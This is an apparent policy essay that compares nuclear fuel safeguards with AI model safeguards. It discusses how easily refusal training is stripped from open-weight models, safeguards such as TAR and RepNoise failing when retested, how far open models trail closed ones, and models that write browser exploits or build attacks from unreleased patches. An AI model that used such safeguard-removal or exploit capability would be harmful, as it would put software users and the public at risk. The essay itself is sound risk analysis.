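A state needs an enrichment plant to turn low-enriched uranium into weapons material, and Iraq did not have one in 1990. How hard it is to undo an AI model's safeguard depends on how the developer built it. Removing refusal training takes little effort, while restoring knowledge that the developer filtered out takes much more training and suitable data.

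The computing part of that cost will probably fall. If the price of computing halved every two years, computing that costs attackers $10,000 today would cost them about $300 in ten years. Cheaper computing would not help them find experts or assemble hazardous data, so a safeguard that forces them to do either should last longer than one that only makes them run more training steps.

Better technology made enrichment easier too, so this difference is partly a matter of speed. But each state that wants highly enriched uranium still has to enrich its own or obtain it from someone else. With an open-weight model, one successful attacker can publish the altered version for everyone to use.

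### Protection that fades without a schedule

Regulators can calculate when spent fuel will stop being self-protecting, but nobody can predict when a model safeguard will fail, because a better attack could appear at any time. The TAR and RepNoise safeguards looked durable until other researchers repeated the tests.

The nuclear practice of planning for when a barrier stops working is still worth copying for AI. The developer of a hosted model can retest its safeguards regularly and improve them when they fail, so they may even get stronger. An open-weight model's safeguards stay as they were at release, while attackers keep learning how to get around them. Regulators should therefore treat safeguards on released weights as temporary and plan for them to fail at an unknown time.

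### Many suppliers and a short lead

The United States could attach conditions to its highly enriched uranium unless the buyer had another supplier, as the FRM-II reactor in Munich did. Open-weight models are more like the Munich case, because developers in China, the United States, France and the United Arab Emirates have released them, and a user who dislikes one developer's conditions can choose another model.

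How long a closed developer can keep an ability restricted therefore depends partly on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. There are several estimates of this gap from 2026. For each day from January to late May, Edwards and Emberson at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July) and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (an Epoch analysis from the autumn) compared models on cybersecurity tasks. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* used an index of general ability and counted back to the first public closed model with the same score.

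| Estimate | Ability | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, autumn | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December | General | 93 days for the best model; 177 days for the best American one |

Epoch's figure rises to six months if the open-weight model's estimated score must exceed the closed model's. Edwards and Emberson think the true gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers do not always release their best models. AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks, but on long simulated attacks it matched one from almost seven months earlier.

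These numbers show no clear trend. AISI's estimate of the gap had narrowed from a range of 6–10 months in 2025, while Epoch's had widened slightly from an average of three months. The gap also changes between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, because no better open-weight model had been released in the meantime.

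Raschka's figures also suggest that if controls eliminated Chinese releases, the gap would grow from about three months to about six, and the best remaining model would be Amazon's Ergo.

Weaker models can still attract attackers because they are cheap. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports tests by the evaluation company Vals, in which models tried to break into simulated company networks. An open-weight DeepSeek model achieved 73% of the objectives at $2 to $3 per attempt, while a restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81% at $17 to $46.

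Chips are a better match for conditional fuel supply. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the developer of the GLM models has reportedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. The article estimates that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind if developers of closed models also stop others from training on those models' answers.

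Restricting supply also gives customers a reason to become independent of the supplier, as American officials once feared would happen with uranium enrichment. DeepSeek is already trying to move from foreign chips to Huawei's.

### What a delay is worth

Switching a research reactor from HEU to LEU stops a thief who cannot enrich uranium, but it only delays a state with centrifuges. By Heinonen's estimates, enriching the LEU to weapons grade adds about 1.3 months to the one month needed to make metal components. Other governments have this long to act:

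time to respond = time the state needs − time until someone notices

If inspectors notice after one month, a state that began with weapons-grade fuel has already made its components, so nobody has time to respond. A state that began with LEU needs 2.3 months, which leaves 1.3 months to respond. That might be enough for a response that governments had prepared in advance, but probably not for negotiating new sanctions and waiting for them to work.

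Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 had a comparable effect. It kept the model from ordinary criminals, but a state with expert hackers or its own AI developers could still work towards similar abilities by other means. In August, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 with open weights. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic found GLM-5.3 wrote complete browser exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, close to Mythos Preview's 56.

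On that test, the head start lasted about four months. In Barry's broader comparison, GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind the best closed models, so other abilities probably took longer to spread. Either way, the restriction held back criminals only until someone else published a comparable model, whereas LEU stops a thief from making a bomb for as long as the thief cannot enrich it.

Some companies used the four months well. Mediafax quotes a summary of a study comparing 13 large American firms that had early access to Mythos Preview with 267 Chinese technology firms. The American firms disclosed about 120% more software flaws, or roughly 36 extra per firm each month. That would come to almost 1,900 extra flaws across the 13 firms over four months.

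The gain was only about 40% when measured against 26 large non-Chinese firms, which are a closer match. If the same starting rate of 29 flaws a month applies, that gain is about 600 flaws over the four months. Part of this smaller gain may also reflect which 13 firms Anthropic chose.

Finding a flaw protects users only once they install the fix. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, by studying patches that had not yet reached users. With a four-month head start, a company that repairs a flaw in two months and delivers the update in another month would finish in time, but one that needs six months in total would leave its customers exposed for two.

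Delaying attackers' access to an AI model can have lasting value in cybersecurity, because flaws repaired during the delay stay repaired after attackers get the model. In the nuclear example, if other governments do nothing with their six weeks, the state still gets its weapon. Biological weapons are probably closer to the nuclear case. Nobody can send out immunity to a new pathogen like a software update, so a delay of a few months would help much less unless a vaccine or another defence was nearly ready.
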